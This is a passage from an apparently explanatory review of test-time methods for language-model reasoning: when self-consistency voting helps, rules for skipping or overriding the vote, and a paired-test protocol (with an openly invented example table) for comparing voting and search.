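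This predicts only which answer would win a longer vote. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, the program stops after four samples and returns it. *CITE* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for stopping early, but it also guarantees only that the answer is the most common one, whether or not it is right. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews versions that also use token probabilities, a learned score for each chain, or the estimated difficulty of the question.

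*When Self-Consistency Hurts*, by Yang and colleagues, gives a rule for deciding whether to vote at all. The language model first answers greedily. A simple statistical model then uses the token probabilities, the length of the answer and features of the question's text, such as the number of digits, to predict whether a vote would help. For one of the four language models, a single confidence measure worked better. The table pools GSM8K and MATH-500, with 400 questions per row. Always voting takes five passes per question, where a pass is one generated chain.

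| Model | Never vote | Rule | Always vote | Passes with rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 28.5% | about 29.4% | 30.0% | 1.56 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 16.5% | about 16.8% | 17.0% | 1.03 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 30.0% | about 35.8% | 36.3% | 3.21 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 12.5% | about 14.5% | 14.8% | 2.68 |

The rule removes 36% to 79% of the compute, or 25% to 79% if the greedy chain can't serve as one of the five votes. It keeps about 98% to 99% of the accuracy of always voting, but with Qwen, never voting keeps 95% to 97%. For the compressed Qwen, the rule was almost the same as never voting, since it skipped the vote on 99.3% of questions.

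The Gemma results are more interesting because the rule seems to have found some of the questions where voting helps. Voting on the same share of questions picked at random would have given the 16-bit model a score of about 33.5%. The uncertainty is large, though, because the lower bounds of the 95% intervals for the share of accuracy kept range from 76% to 86%, and the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to report the results. The rule also never beat voting on every question, so it saved compute without reducing the net harm.

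Liu and colleagues report a far larger gain. With ten votes, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 86.0% to 97.4% when the model answered hard questions only once and used the best prompt for each question. But this is an upper bound, because identifying the hard questions and the best prompts requires knowing the right answers. A question counts as hard if some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

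In another test, Qwen2.5-7B made these choices itself on GSM8K. When it judged difficulty, it tended to call questions easy, and it scored almost the same as with ordinary voting. When it picked the prompt, it chose plain CoT for 99.7% of questions, so its scores almost matched those of plain CoT. The jump to 97.4% therefore shows how much accuracy would improve if the correct answers were known when making the choices.

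It is also hard to know when to stop a single chain before it loses a right answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by only about 2 points, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 usable rules tested on the smaller of two models raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

### Replacing the winning answer

A program can also take the vote first and then decide whether to override it. Terry Ma and Aidan Zhang tested this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. When a vote over 16 samples was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. Even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would therefore leave more than half of the errors uncorrected.

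They then gathered eight new answers per question and replaced the majority answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer. When the new answers came from the same model, the majority answer changed in 1.0% of cases if five of the eight had to agree, and never if seven or eight had to. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, the new answers usually split too widely for five to agree, and in 31% of cases at least five repeated the same wrong answer.

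Programs written by the model and then executed did better. When six of eight had to agree instead of five, they still corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but no vote changed when the model only predicted what the same programs would print. This suggests that execution matters, although the changes came from only five questions.

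The largest gains came from a stronger helper model. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 69.6% by voting over its own 16 reasoning chains, and letting five of eight answers from Qwen3-30B overrule that vote raised the score to 83.6%. But a plain vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's chains had added nothing. Combining Qwen3-30B with GPT-OSS-20B, a model closer to it in accuracy, also gave no significant advantage over Qwen3-30B alone. Someone with access to a clearly better model should therefore use that model alone.

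The level of agreement among candidates may still help to decide when a vote needs checking. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), which studies models that operate websites, replaced the vote over the next action with another model call that chose the action. The extra call helped most on steps where the candidates disagreed, but it sometimes overturned a correct action when they already agreed.

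### A test to run before adopting a method

Because these signals transfer so poorly, anyone who plans to use voting or search should test it on their own questions. A workable test has five steps:

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** They should resemble the ones the model will face. Use half to settle prompts, thresholds and the number of branches, and keep the other half for the final comparison.
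2. **Run plain CoT twice.** The answers that change between the two runs show how much variation to expect when the method stays the same.
3. **Match the cost of voting and search.** Run the search first and count all its tokens, including those the evaluator reads and writes. If it uses 12,000 per question and a chain uses 800, give the vote 15 chains. If the model has an effort setting, also try one longer chain at about the same cost.
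4. **Count help and harm separately.** Fix beforehand how to treat ties and outputs with no usable answer, and report how many of those there were.
5. **Run a paired test.** McNemar's test, which appeared earlier with the compressed Qwen, needs only the two counts from step 4.

Invented results for 400 held-out questions might look like this:

| Comparison | Helped | Harmed | Net | Test statistic |
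|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second chain against first | 30 | 29 | +1 | 0.0 |
| Vote against first chain | 44 | 20 | +24 | 8.3 |
| Search against first chain | 46 | 26 | +20 | 5.0 |
| Search against vote | 18 | 22 | −4 | 0.2 |

Both methods appear to beat a single chain, since both exceed the usual threshold of 3.84. A simple correction for the three comparisons between methods raises the threshold to about 5.7, which only voting exceeds. There is no sign that search is better than voting. Voting turned 20 right answers wrong, but running plain CoT again did the same to 29, so not all 20 should be attributed to voting.

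Detecting small differences between methods requires many questions. If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy requires roughly 300 questions, and a 2-point difference requires about 2,000. Repeated runs on the same questions make each estimate steadier but don't replace new questions. Ma and Zhang therefore average the runs for each question and resample whole questions to calculate their margins of error.

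The same data can be used to test a rule for when to vote. The rule should beat always voting, never voting, and voting on a random selection of questions as large as the share the rule selects. Its threshold has to be set on the first half of the questions.

When the input is a document, a reviewer who doesn't know which method produced which text should mark every unsupported claim in both the final answer and the reasoning behind it. For a vote, the reasoning to check is one chain picked at random from those that gave the winning answer, and for a search, it is the path returned. A second reviewer should check a sample of the marks. The reviewers should also count the relevant facts that each answer leaves out, because a method can avoid unsupported claims by producing very few claims.
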